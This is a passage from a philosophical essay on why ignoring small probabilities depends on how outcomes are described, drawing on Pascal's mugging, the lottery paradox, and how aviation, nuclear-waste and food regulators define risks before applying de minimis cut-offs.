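Barrington finds a similar fault in a rule by the philosopher Lee-Stronach, which compares the probability of each state with that of its most probable alternative. Suppose an act is safe with a probability of 0.998 and violates a duty with a probability of 0.002. If the agent ignores any state less than 0.003 times as probable as the most probable one, she ignores the violation, and the act is permissible. If the safe state is divided into two equal halves, the most probable state has a probability of only 0.499, the cut-off falls to about 0.0015, and the violation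 counts. With enough divisions of the safe state, even a minute risk of violating a duty would make the act forbidden, whereas dividing the bad possibility made Doris's launch permissible.

### The dartboard

In some cases, no positive threshold is low enough for any outcome to count. Kosonen imagines an ideally shaped dart and a dartboard on which every point leads to a different utility. If the dart is equally likely to land anywhere, the chance of hitting a given region is that region's share of the board's area. A single point has no area, so the probability of hitting any particular point is zero. The dart will hit some point, but naive discounting ignores every one of them. Kosonen notes that an agent can sometimes rescue the rule by lowering her threshold until some outcomes count. That can't work here because zero is below every positive threshold, so the only remedy is not to discount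 at all.

Expected utility theory deals with such cases by replacing the sum with an integral, which adds up value over ranges rather than single points. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, someone will live for x happy years, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. No exact length has a positive probability, but the integral of x from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so the prospect is worth half a year.

To use naive discounting, an agent would first have to divide the year into intervals. Suppose she ignores probabilities below Buffon's general threshold of about 1 in 10,000. If she divides the year into hours, each hour has a probability of 1 in 8,760, so she counts them all and gets about half a year. If she divides it into minutes, each minute has a probability of 1 in 525,600, so she counts none.

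Kosonen mentions the reply that these cases hardly matter because, in nearly all the cases people care about, some outcome has a positive probability. But one such outcome doesn't make the rule safe to use. If the loss in the earlier lottery, with its 98% chance of gaining exactly 10, could be any amount between 998 and 1,002, the gain would have a positive probability but each exact loss would have a probability of zero. The rule would therefore ignore the whole 2% risk, however low the threshold is. People often face losses that vary continuously, such as a delay, an illness of uncertain length or a dose of radiation.

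### Pooling risks

A coarser description has the opposite effect, because it can combine several negligible risks into one that is above the threshold. Kosonen describes a case where someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. The chance that the falling bullet will hit any particular person is negligible, but it is very likely to hit someone.

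Suppose the crowd has 20,000 people, all equally at risk, and the bullet has a 40% chance of hitting one of them. Each person's risk is then 1 in 50,000. If t is 1 in 10,000, an agent who lists the possible victims separately ignores every injury. If she counts "someone is hit" as one outcome, she has to consider the 40% risk, as she should. Kosonen's own point is that people who ignore small probabilities must accept that a prospect can be better for each individual and still be worse overall. Otherwise they would permit terrible harms for the sake of trivial benefits.

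It is natural to group the possible injuries in this example because they are similar and have the same cause, but an agent can also pool unrelated risks. Suppose someone with a threshold of 1% is deciding whether to go away for the weekend. If she goes, she has a 0.3% chance of each of four mishaps: a burglary at home, a broken ankle, food poisoning and a stolen wallet. She ignores each one on its own. But if at most one of them will happen, she could instead describe them as a 1.2% chance that something goes badly wrong, which she has to count. If she listed only three mishaps, the total would be 0.9% and she could ignore them all. Whether the burglary counts therefore depends on how many unrelated mishaps she lists with it.

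Kosonen discusses a similar jump in a long series of gambles, where one more gamble takes the total chance of a good result past the threshold. She suggests the threshold might be vague. A vague threshold would make the jump from 0.9% to 1.2% less abrupt, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent should consider the four mishaps together or one at a time.

Pooling can also bring back the remote possibilities that the rule is meant to exclude. The earlier gamble, with a 0.001 chance of a jackpot worth 10,000 and a 0.5 chance of a modest win worth 10, was worth only about 5 under the rule. If we treat the jackpot and the modest win as a single outcome, "a win", that outcome has a probability of 0.501 and an average utility of about 29.9. The gamble is then worth 15 again, as it is under ordinary expected utility theory.

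Pascal could do the same with the mugger's promise. He might think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will feel guilty and return the wallet. If he pools this with the promised reward as "the mugger gives something back", the combined outcome's probability is above a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The reward then adds its full 100 expected days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. At the extreme, an agent pools everything that might happen into one outcome. That outcome has a probability of 1 and an average utility equal to the prospect's ordinary expected utility, so the rule ignores nothing.

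Because the jackpot is worth a thousand times as much as the modest win, a defender of naive discounting could deny that "a win" is one outcome and require everything within an outcome to have the same utility. This would rule out the pooled win and Pascal's pooled reward. But it would also stop the agent in the 2% lottery from treating losses of 998, 999, 1,001 and 1,002 as one outcome. She would have to use the finer description, and under the rule she should then accept.

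## Choosing a standard level of detail

Under naive discounting, what the agent in the 2% lottery should do depends on whether she describes the loss as one outcome or as four, and she is free to do either. A defender of the rule can remove this freedom by fixing a standard level of detail for everyone to use. The standard must be coarse enough that a serious risk isn't split into outcomes improbable enough to ignore, but fine enough that the mugger's promised reward can't count as part of some more probable outcome. It also needs an independent justification. If the only way to find the right description is to check which one leads to the right choice, we have to know the right choice already, and the rule can't help us make it.

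### Distinguishing outcomes by preference

According to Kosonen, the most obvious non-arbitrary standard is *individuation by preference*, on which two outcomes are different if and only if the agent prefers one to the other. Each level of utility a prospect might lead to is then a single outcome, however it comes about. If someone is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple, these are the same outcome, and she has to consider it if their combined probability reaches the threshold, even if neither probability does alone.

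This makes irrelevant detail harmless. In the raffle with numbered mugs, someone who doesn't care about the numbers faces two outcomes, a car and a mug. She also can no longer split a disaster into less probable outcomes by adding unrelated coin tosses to its description. The rule still protects Pascal, because he is very unlikely to get anything as good as 1,000 quadrillion happy days in any way.

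But people's actual preferences can be odd. A superstitious man who ranks all the mugs by their numbers faces 10,000 outcomes again. Kosonen contrasts her standard with a principle from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), under which two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it isn't rational to care about the number on a mug, the superstitious man has only two outcomes, like everyone else.

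Broome proposed his principle to deal with apparent violations of transitivity, not to defend a probability threshold. Maurice, for example, prefers Rome to a climbing holiday because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go climbing than stay at home, because he thinks turning down the climbing trip to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to violate transitivity, but they don't if "staying at home" and "staying at home after turning down the mountains" are different outcomes. If agents could always draw such distinctions, however, no set of preferences would violate transitivity, and the requirement would be empty. Broome's principle therefore distinguishes two outcomes only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* reviews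 attempts to solve this problem and argues that they all leave the requirements of rationality either too permissive or unjustified.

The principle has a similar weakness when used as a standard for discounting, because an agent needs to know which preferences are rational before she can count the outcomes. On a permissive view, a fondness for the number 7 is as rational as any other taste, so the principle treats the mugs as different outcomes even for someone who doesn't care about their numbers. A stricter view would merge the mugs, but it can't merge outcomes that differ in value. It is rational to prefer losing 998 to losing 1,002, so on either view the 2% loss is four outcomes, and the agent should accept the lottery.

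Kosonen raises this problem for the risk of human extinction. Extinction on 15 February and extinction on 16 February differ slightly in value, so they are different outcomes if we distinguish outcomes by their utilities. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct in the next century, and every day is equally likely. A century has about 36,525 days, so the chance of extinction on any particular day is about 1 in 365,000. An agent with Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 would ignore all of these outcomes, and therefore the whole 10% risk.

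Monton's threshold is much lower, at 1 in 2 quadrillion. Specifying the date of extinction to the second is not enough to get below it, since each outcome still has a probability of about 1 in 32 billion. But the value of an extinction also depends on how many people die and how much they suffer. If these details can vary in about 64,000 equally likely ways for each second, every outcome falls below the threshold. Kosonen concludes that it is absurd to distinguish outcomes in this way and then discount them, because the total risk could be arbitrarily high.

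Elsewhere in her thesis she is more lenient, writing that individuation by preference may satisfy some people, provided that an agent left with no outcomes lowers her threshold. But lowering the threshold can make things worse. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a prospect has 500 slightly different gains, each with a probability of 0.199%, and one loss with a probability of 0.5%. All 501 outcomes are below the threshold. As the agent lowers it, the loss is the first outcome to count, and rescaling then raises its probability to 100%, even though she has a 99.5% chance of a gain. If she lowers the threshold further until the gains count too, she is ignoring nothing and might as well maximise expected utility.

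### Grouping outcomes of similar value

The four losses in the lottery are so alike that separating them seems pedantic. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a version of discounting in which the agent groups outcomes before she applies the threshold. Grouping helps with prospects whose outcomes vary continuously, such as living for a random fraction of a year. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the agent can divide the year into 10,000 equal intervals of about 53 minutes. Each interval is just probable enough to count, so she values the prospect at half a year, as she should.

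The agent also needs to know when to stop grouping, since putting everything into one group is the same as maximising expected utility. The post compares two prospects, either of which she could get by giving up one guaranteed unit of utility. The threshold for ignoring a probability is 1 in a million.

| | Prospect A | Prospect B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger prize | 10 million | 10 million |
| Smaller prize | 1 | 9 million |
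| Probability of each prize | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Value if the two prizes form one group | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| Value if groups can't span more than a factor of ten | 0 | 12.7 |

If the agent groups both prizes together, the group's probability is about 1.3 in a million, above the threshold, so she should give up her sure unit for either prospect. But in prospect A she would be giving it up for a 1 in 1.5 million chance of an enormous prize, which is the kind of gamble the threshold was meant to exclude. The post therefore adds a tolerance, so that the agent may group only outcomes with close enough values, for instance within a factor of ten. She then ignores both prizes in A but still counts the prizes in B.

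Grouping by value has an advantage over individuation by preference, because it limits the total probability that the agent can ignore. Each group she ignores has a probability below t, so if there are k groups, the total she ignores is less than k × t. Suppose all the gains and losses she might face are smaller than a trillion units, and each group covers a factor of ten. That makes twelve groups of gains, twelve of losses, and one for anything smaller than a single unit. With a threshold of 1 in a million, she ignores less than 25 in a million, so she can't ignore the whole of a 10% risk of extinction within this range, however many dates she lists.

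It also keeps the value of the St. Petersburg game modest. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, naive discounting includes only the first thirteen flips and values the game at about $13. If prizes between $10,000 and $100,000 form one group, the prizes for the fourteenth, fifteenth and sixteenth flips have a combined probability of about 1 in 9,400. They are then included, which raises the game's value to about $16. The next group of prizes has a probability of only about 1 in 75,000, so the agent ignores it.

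It is hard to decide how wide the groups should be and where they should begin and end, and setting a tolerance doesn't settle this. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1%, and her tolerance lets her group outcomes within a factor of ten of each other. A gamble offers prizes of 100, 500 and 2,500, each with a probability of 0.6%, and otherwise nothing. She can group 100 with 500, or 500 with 2,500, but not all three. If she groups the two smaller prizes, she ignores the largest and values the gamble at about 3.6. If she groups the two larger prizes, she ignores the smallest and values it at about 18. If she is offered a sure 10 instead of the gamble, she should accept under the first grouping and refuse under the second.

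Fixing the edges in advance would remove this choice, but would separate some almost identical outcomes. An edge at 1,000 would split the 2% loss into two groups of 1% each. Each would only just meet the original threshold of 1%. With a threshold of 1.5%, the agent would ignore both groups and accept the lottery, though she would have counted the loss if the edge had been at 1,010. Beckstead and Thomas remark that probability has no natural threshold between high and low. Utility also lacks a natural boundary between similar and different outcomes.

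Groups defined by a factor of ten also depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which is supposed to be arbitrary. Adding 10 million to every utility makes no difference to an agent who maximises expected utility. But it changes the utilities in prospect A to 20 million, 10,000,001 and 10 million, which all fit in one group. The agent then ignores nothing and should accept the prospect she previously valued at zero. A defender could measure gains and losses from a fixed baseline, as Beckstead and Thomas do for their own purposes, but would then have to justify the baseline.

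A fixed width, such as 1,000 units, doesn't depend on the zero point. But a width suited to one decision will be useless for another. If one unit is a happy day for one person, a width of 1,000 would lump together most of what happens to her in a year. It would also separate extinctions that happen a day apart, since a day of life for everyone on Earth is worth billions of units.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* acknowledges that its method fails for a prospect with two million equally likely outcomes, each worth a hundred times as much as the one before. No two outcomes are close enough in value to group, so each falls below a threshold of 1 in a million and the agent ignores them all. The paper's defense is that no theory handles this prospect sensibly, since even its expected value is many orders of magnitude away from almost every outcome. That seems fair, because at this threshold the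 agent can ignore everything only if there are more than a million groups, and such a prospect is bizarre. With a threshold of 1%, though, the 25 groups in the earlier example could lead the agent to ignore nearly a quarter of the total probability, even in an ordinary prospect.

### Lowering the threshold for finer descriptions

A defender could instead let the agent describe a prospect as finely as she likes, and lower the threshold to match. The simplest way is to set the threshold at t = c/n, where c is a constant and n is the number of possibilities she distinguishes. Boris distinguishes two, a safe launch and a malfunction, and has a threshold of 0.003, so c is 0.006. Doris distinguishes three, so her threshold is 0.002. Each of her two disasters has a probability of exactly 0.002, so she has to count both, and she gets the same advice as Boris.

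Barrington replied with the case of Morris, who may fire his slightly safer missile until someone adds a lottery that awards one of 1,000 prizes for a safe launch. Morris now distinguishes 1,001 possibilities, so the formula lowers his threshold from 0.003 to about 0.000006. The chance of a malfunction is still 0.0029, but that is now almost 500 times the threshold, so he isn't allowed to fire. Changing the formula won't help, because the malfunction is more probable than any one prize.

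The same thing can happen to Pascal. If he uses this formula and describes in enough detail what will happen if the mugger is lying, his threshold falls below 1 in 10 quadrillion. Including the results of 46 coin tosses is enough. He then has to count the promised reward, so he hands over his wallet. A moving threshold therefore lets an agent make a remote possibility count by dividing all the others, whereas a fixed one let her ignore a serious risk by dividing the risk itself.

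Lowering the threshold only for the part of the description that has become finer still requires a standard level of detail. Doris would test her two disasters against a lower threshold because they are parts of one malfunction, while Morris would lower the threshold for his prizes and keep the original one for the malfunction. This gives sensible advice in both cases, but the agent can apply it only if she already knows which possibilities are parts of which larger one. She is therefore using a standard coarse partition and testing its members against a fixed threshold.

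A moving threshold also causes trouble when the agent gets a new option. Barrington describes a clinician with an absolute duty not to kill her patients. She can inject an ordinary vaccine, which has a 1 in 100 million chance of being fatally defective, a pink one, which has a 1 in a million chance, or nothing. Barrington imagines a defender who deliberately places the threshold between the two risks, but the formula c/n can also put it there. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 80 million when the clinician distinguishes three states: neither vaccine is defective, the pink one is, or the ordinary one is. She then ignores the risk from the ordinary vaccine but counts the risk from the pink one, so she ranks the ordinary vaccine first, no injection second and the pink vaccine last.

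Suppose a blue vaccine becomes available, with a risk of 1 in a billion. It adds a fourth state, so the threshold falls to about 1 in 107 million, and the risk from the ordinary vaccine now counts. The clinician correctly ranks the blue vaccine first, but she now prefers giving no injection to giving the ordinary vaccine, although neither option has changed. This violates the principle of *Irrelevant Alternatives*, under which adding an option should not change how someone ranks the existing options. For example, if someone prefers an apple to an orange, offering her a banana shouldn't make her prefer the orange to the apple.

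### Letting the question set the partition

People usually start with a question, such as "Will the missile hit anyone?", rather than a list of everything that could happen. The possible answers to the question form a partition. The agent could then apply the threshold to those answers, without claiming that her partition is right for every purpose.

Some philosophers take this approach to belief, in response to the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961. Suppose a person believes anything with a probability above 99%, and also believes whatever follows from her beliefs taken together. She knows a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so she believes of each one that it will lose. She must then also believe that no ticket will win, which she knows is false. The paradox resembles the outcome individuation problem because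 in both, someone dismisses many small possibilities one at a time, even though one of them is certain to come true.

In *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), Hannes Leitgeb requires a rational person's beliefs to be stable, meaning that they stay probable when she learns anything compatible with them. When a question has finitely many answers and she gives each some chance of being true, this means she may rule out some answers only if each remaining answer is more probable than all the excluded ones put together. If she asks which ticket will win, she can't rule out any of them, because no ticket is more likely to win than another. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, "no" has a probability of 99.9% and "yes" has 0.1%, so she may believe that it will lose. What she may believe therefore depends on the question, and she avoids the contradiction by not combining answers to different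 questions.

In *A Geo-Logical Solution to the Lottery Paradox* (2012), Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly also make belief relative to a question. On their approach, a person rules out any answer that is much less probable than the most probable one. Lee-Stronach's rule for ignoring states has the same form, so dividing the most probable answer into more specific ones can bring back an answer the person had ruled out.

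Leitgeb's test does better than naive discounting when someone divides the improbable side of a question. In the 2% lottery, the losses have a combined probability of 2% whether the agent lists one loss or four, and the gain has a probability of 98%, so she may believe that she will gain. But dividing the probable side can still change the result. If the gain could take fifty slightly different values, each would have a probability of 1.96%, less than the 2% probability of a loss, so she could no longer rule out a loss.

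A theory of belief can tolerate some relativity of this kind because a person keeps her probabilities alongside her beliefs. Someone who believes ticket 1 will lose still knows it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and she can use that number to decide what to pay for it. If she later asks which ticket will win, she can suspend judgement without losing anything.

This defence does not carry over to choice. Doris has to hold her fire if she asks whether her missile will hit anyone, but she may launch if she asks how many people it will kill. She can answer the two questions separately, but she must either launch or not. She can't use her full probabilities to decide, because the rule excludes some of them from the decision. The 2% lottery shows that a belief can be rational and still be a bad basis for action. By Leitgeb's test, the agent may believe that she will gain 10, but playing has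 an expected utility of −10.2.

Perhaps the decision can determine the right level of detail. An agent choosing between two options could distinguish two states only if a different option is better in each. In the lottery, she would do better to refuse whether the loss is 998 or 1,002, so those states belong together and the 2% risk counts. Doris would do better not to fire in either state where her missile malfunctions, so she would combine those states and get the same advice as Boris.

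Unfortunately, this standard also groups modest gains with enormous ones. The earlier gamble offered a 0.001 chance of a jackpot worth 10,000 and a 0.5 chance of a win worth 10, and the agent's threshold was 1 in 500. If the alternative is a sure 8, the gamble is better in both of those states, so she groups them, counts the jackpot, and values the gamble at 15. If the alternative is a sure 12, the gamble is better only in the jackpot state, so she ignores that state and values the gamble at about 5. If Pascal's wallet would come back with an extra coin in it, he would again have to group the chance of getting it back with the mugger's promise, because paying would be better in both states.

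In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith warns that allowing agents to ignore small risks could at worst cause the whole framework of decision theory to collapse, a danger he thinks Lee-Stronach also saw. He keeps the idea of a negligible risk, but proposes that an agent should judge whether a risk is negligible by how *abnormal* the outcome would be rather than by its probability. If a possibility is only as abnormal as the most normal way it could come about, then however finely the agent divides a disaster, at least one part will be no more abnormal than the whole, so she can't make all of it negligible by dividing it. But abnormality is a poor guide in games of chance. Fifty tails in a row seems no more abnormal than any other exact sequence of fifty flips, so an agent who ignored only abnormal outcomes might still have to count the largest St. Petersburg prizes.

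An institution can also choose a standard question before any particular decision comes up, as safety regulators do. Boris and Doris would get the same advice if their armies had agreed to count any civilian deaths from a malfunction as one outcome. The armies would have to agree before anyone knew which launches this would forbid, or each commander could argue for the description that allowed a launch.

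## How regulators define a risk before applying a cut-off

Safety agencies have used probability cut-offs for decades, and they face the same problem as the armies of Boris and Doris. Unless an agency defines in advance what counts as one risk, a manufacturer can divide a serious risk into parts that each look acceptable. Lawyers call a rule that exempts very small risks a *de minimis* rule, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

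The legal scholar Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, defines de minimis rules broadly. A procedure includes a de minimis test if officials must check whether an outcome's probability is above or below a low threshold, and the answer affects their choice. In some procedures, a risk below the threshold needs no further action, while officials analyze a risk above it more fully. In others, officials leave improbable outcomes out of their calculations, as in naive discounting.

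Adler defines an outcome as a set of possible worlds, each of which is a complete history of the universe. Any single history is far too improbable to reach a threshold, so officials cannot usefully apply a de minimis test until someone specifies which histories to group together. One test might group all the histories in which a particular person dies of cancer, and another all those with an earthquake of a certain size.

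One of Adler's examples is the "100-year flood", the level that floodwater has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. The chance that the water peaks at any exact height, such as 5.31 metres, is negligible. But the definition groups together all floods above a level, so it makes no difference whether flood planners measure in metres or millimetres. This works because floods have a natural order from small to large. The ways an aircraft can fail are harder to put on one scale, so aviation regulators work from a list.

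### Dividing an accident rate among failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way for a manufacturer to show that a large airplane's systems are safe enough. Engineers list the airplane's *failure conditions*, such as a loss of cabin pressure, and classify each by how bad its effects would be. The worse the effects, the less probable the condition has to be.

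| Class | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

According to the FAA, these figures go back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in every million hours of flight, and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. It concluded that these hazards should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. But checking every hazard to show that the total stayed below this figure was hardly practical. The authority therefore assumed that an airplane has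 no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion is therefore a hundredth of a total. The authority did not set it by asking how small a probability must be to be ignored.

The limit on each condition keeps the total risk at the intended rate only if the airplane has no more catastrophic failure conditions than assumed. An airplane with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure once every 2 million hours, five times the intended rate. The FAA can also accept a calculated probability of three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion, so even a hundred conditions could produce three times the intended rate.

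Several risks can also add up to a serious one when none of them is serious alone. The FAA describes a failure condition as "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to happen during the working life of all airplanes of a given type. Suppose a type flies 60 million hours in total. A single condition at the limit of one failure per billion flight hours would happen 0.06 times on average, so it fits the description. A hundred such conditions would together cause about six catastrophic failures.

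The FAA's definitions make it difficult for a manufacturer to meet the limit by splitting a condition into smaller and smaller parts. Engineers calculate a condition's probability by dividing the number of times they expect it to occur, over the life of all airplanes of that type, by the total hours flown. They count every occurrence, whatever the cause. If a condition has ten possible causes, each with a probability of 0.5 in a billion per hour, its probability is about five in a billion per hour, which exceeds the limit even though each cause alone would meet it.

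The FAA says engineers should usually assign a probability of 1 to any discrete condition that the airplane is designed for, including flight on instruments in poor visibility. A manufacturer therefore can't divide a failure into one in clear weather and one in cloud, and make the second look less probable by multiplying it by the chance of cloud. Engineers also have to identify failures of the airplane's functions before considering how particular systems carry out those functions, so adding components doesn't lengthen the list of functional failures. They must consider failures in combination too, because several that are each minor or major can be catastrophic together.

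The FAA doesn't rely on a probability limit for some failures. Engineers have to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however improbable, and design the airplane so that the result isn't catastrophic. The exceptions are narrow, such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. The FAA also treats several failures as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. If the same electrical fault could stop two pumps, the loss of both counts as one failure, and the manufacturer can't multiply their two small probabilities to get a much smaller one.

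### Events defined too narrowly

To learn that a condition is below the FAA's limits, engineers have to find it and estimate its probability, so the limits aren't instructions to ignore anything. The American rules for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, are closer to naive discounting. The Department of Energy had to predict how the repository would perform over thousands of years, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) required it to leave out "very unlikely" features, events and processes, meaning those with less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring per year.

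An earlier version in the Code of Federal Regulations put the cut-off at one chance in 10,000 within 10,000 years of disposal. For an event that is equally likely every year, this is equivalent to an annual limit of 1 in 100,000,000 (1/10,000 divided by 10,000), but only over that period. A later copy of the rule on the legal website FindLaw requires some assessments to continue beyond 10,000 years and keeps the annual limit for earthquakes and volcanic activity. Over a million years, an event just below that limit has a chance of almost 1%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for the whole million years would be a hundred times stricter. Choosing how finely to describe a risk therefore includes choosing the length of time it covers.

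The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would have to license the repository, foresaw that the department could exclude too much by describing events too finely. Under the NRC's 2003 *Yucca Mountain Review Plan*, staff check whether the department defined events below the cut-off "too narrowly" and wrongly left them out. They do a similar check on *scenario classes*, which are groups of possible futures for the repository. These classes must be mutually exclusive and complete, so they form a partition. When the department excludes a class, staff look at related classes to see whether it was excluded because it was defined too narrowly.

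One example is the plan's treatment of *criticality*, an accidental nuclear chain reaction in the waste. Suppose the repository held 10,000 packages of waste, each with a 1 in 200 billion chance per year of a chain reaction inside it. If a chain reaction in each package counted as a separate event, every event would fall far below the cut-off. But the chance of a chain reaction in at least one package would be about 1 in 20 million per year, five times the cut-off. To prevent the risk from being ignored by splitting it up this way, the plan allows the initial screening to divide criticality only by location: inside the packages, near them, or farther away. A chain reaction in any package then counts as the same event.

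Even this division lets the department exclude a total probability above the cut-off. If each of the three locations had a probability just under 1 in 100 million, the department could leave out a total of almost 3 in 100 million. The plan also requires separate estimates for magma that erupts at the surface and magma that stays underground, presumably because they would spread the waste in different ways. Two estimates of 0.8 in 100 million would both fall below the cut-off, although the chance of one or the other would be above it. But an error of two or three times is tolerable, unlike an error of ten thousand times. With a short list of broad events, the department can exclude a total of at most the number of events times the cut-off, the same bound that applied to grouping outcomes of similar value.

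The NRC leaves its staff to judge when an event is defined too narrowly. Another test in the plan could guide them. It lets the department exclude an event if leaving it out would not significantly change the size or timing of people's exposure to radiation. Staff could ask how much the exposure would change if the department left out a whole family of narrowly defined events together. A large change would show that the definitions were too narrow.

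### One additive at a time

American food regulation sets a cut-off for each additive but no limit on the total risk from all of them. The federal Delaney Clause prohibits food additives that cause cancer, but some additives are exempt from it. Adler reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses an exempt additive that may cause cancer only if it adds no more than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of someone who eats more of it than 90% of consumers do.

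The "extra" risk is a difference between two probabilities, like Condorcet's figure. In Adler's illustration, Jim has a 0.01 chance of getting cancer if he is not exposed to a toxin and a 0.0101 chance if he is, so his extra risk is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The method treats any cancer Jim gets as the same outcome, so a company can't lower the calculated risk by listing lung cancer and liver cancer separately, or by distinguishing dates of death. But a company can still lower it by dividing the source of the risk into several, because the method measures the extra risk from one source at a time.

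Suppose a food dye would add four in a million to a consumer's risk. As a single additive, it would fail the test. But suppose the dye is a mixture of five ingredients that contribute equally to that risk. If the company applied for a separate licence for each, every ingredient would add 0.8 in a million and pass, even though the consumer's total risk would be the same.

The total can grow even if no company does this deliberately. If 200 additives each added a risk of one in a million, and their effects simply added up, a person who ate large amounts of all of them would have an extra risk of 1 in 5,000. This is an upper estimate, since few people would eat that much of every additive, but a test applied to each additive separately doesn't limit the total. Airplanes are different because a passenger can only be in one at a time, so certifying a second type doesn't increase the risk per hour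 of flying in the first.

Mumpower's *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management* (1986) found that a cut-off will usually do good or at least no harm, but that the risk it actually permits can sometimes be far from the stated level. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* that the combined effect of multiple risks "has not received sufficient attention". They trace the growing interest in cut-offs partly to advances in chemistry that let laboratories detect hazardous substances at a few parts per billion or even per trillion, which was impossible a decade earlier. As detection improves, an agency has more substances to judge, and the total risk that a fixed cut-off could let through grows with their number.

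The total also depends on how many people are exposed. If 300 million people each had an extra one-in-a-million risk of cancer, about 300 would get it as a result. *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment* therefore recommends that agencies consider the risk to the population as well as to individuals when they set a cut-off. The example of the bullet fired over a crowd raises the same difficulty.

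Regulators also have to specify whose risk they are testing. Many agencies ask about the person with the greatest exposure, but, as Adler notes, who that is depends on how events turn out. A named resident's risk from a waste dump is smaller than the risk to "whoever is most exposed", since she may not be that person. If an agency tested each resident by name, it could find every risk negligible even though somebody was certain to be heavily exposed.

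Agencies also set different cut-offs over different periods, which makes them hard to compare. Adler reports that the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't require an old waste site to be cleaned up if the extra lifetime risk of cancer is below 1 in a million, while the workplace safety agency uses a level of about 1 in 1,000 over a whole working life. The NRC's safety goal for people living near a reactor comes to a 1 in 2 million chance per year of a prompt death from an accident. Over seventy years that is about 1 in 29,000, some 35 times the figure for waste sites, although the annual figure is smaller.

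### Fixing the total first

Suppose an agency sets a limit, T, on the total risk from all harms of a certain kind, and gives each harm on its list a share of T. If every harm stays within its share, the total risk stays within T. If someone then splits a harm into two, the parts have to divide its share between them, so the split doesn't increase the risk allowed. This works for the same reason that splitting an outcome doesn't affect expected utility.

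It also avoids the problem Barrington found with a moving threshold. Suppose an army allows each launch a total probability of at most 0.003 of killing civilians. Boris's missile has a probability of 0.004, and so does Doris's when her two buildings are added together, so neither may fire. Morris may fire, because his missile has a probability of 0.0029. Offering him 1,000 different prizes for a safe launch changes nothing, because prizes aren't harms and so don't count toward the total. The clinician compares the risk from each vaccine with the same total, so the arrival of the blue vaccine doesn't change how she ranks the ordinary one.

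The British authority divided its total allowance into shares only for convenience, because it could not easily add up the probabilities. Suppose two failure conditions have a combined allowance of two in a billion, divided equally. If their probabilities are 1.5 and 0.1 in a billion, the first exceeds its share, but the total of 1.6 in a billion is within the allowance. An agency that could easily add up the probabilities would have no reason to reject the design.

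This fits Adler's view of de minimis tests. He argues that, on a range of moral theories, they are hard to justify for officials who are fully rational and willing to do what morality requires. The best case for them is that they save effort for real officials, who have limited time and attention. But Adler thinks nobody has a good method for telling which cut-offs save enough effort to make up for the mistakes they cause. On this view, an agency can use a partition that isn't uniquely correct, as long as it is easy to use and keeps the total risk from growing too large. A defender of naive discounting needs more than a convenient partition, because the rule is supposed to apply to ideally rational agents too.

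The ethical question is then how large the total should be, and the way an agency divides it doesn't settle that. The British authority started from the accident rate of its day, much as Buffon started from mortality tables, but a past rate doesn't show that a risk is acceptable. The FAA makes a better case for keeping the figures by arguing that airplanes designed with their help, along with the single-failure rule and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. But this is a judgement about the overall level of safety and doesn't support the idea that a probability of one in a billion is negligible in itself. The FAA also warns manufacturers that meeting the figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

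Someone also has to decide what the total covers. If the army's limit of 0.003 applies to each launch, Morris can fire ten missiles, with a nearly 3% chance of killing civilians. If it applies to a whole campaign, he can fire only one. Similarly, an agency that limits the total risk from food additives has to decide whether to count pesticides. Deciding how much to include replaces deciding how finely to divide a risk, and it is easier to debate openly because everyone can see that a narrower total permits more risk overall.

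The FAA's limits also depend on the stakes, as Buffon's did. They fall by a factor of a hundred with each class from minor to catastrophic. If there were always a worse class with a lower limit, no probability would be too small to matter when the stakes were high enough, and the rule would no longer prevent fanaticism. The FAA avoids this by having a worst class, which treats two deaths and several hundred alike. This works for airplanes because one crash can kill only so many people, but the mugger can always promise a larger payoff.

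A cut-off on total probability has a further limitation for an agent who wants to ignore small probabilities when making her own decisions. Suppose she may ignore outcomes with a total probability of up to one in a million, and a gamble offers a one in a million chance of an enormous prize and an equal chance of a disaster. She can ignore the prize or the disaster, but not both, and whether she should accept the gamble depends on which one she ignores. An aviation regulator doesn't face this choice, because its total covers only harms and it adds up their probabilities instead of ignoring them.

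## Cutting off the best and worst outcomes instead

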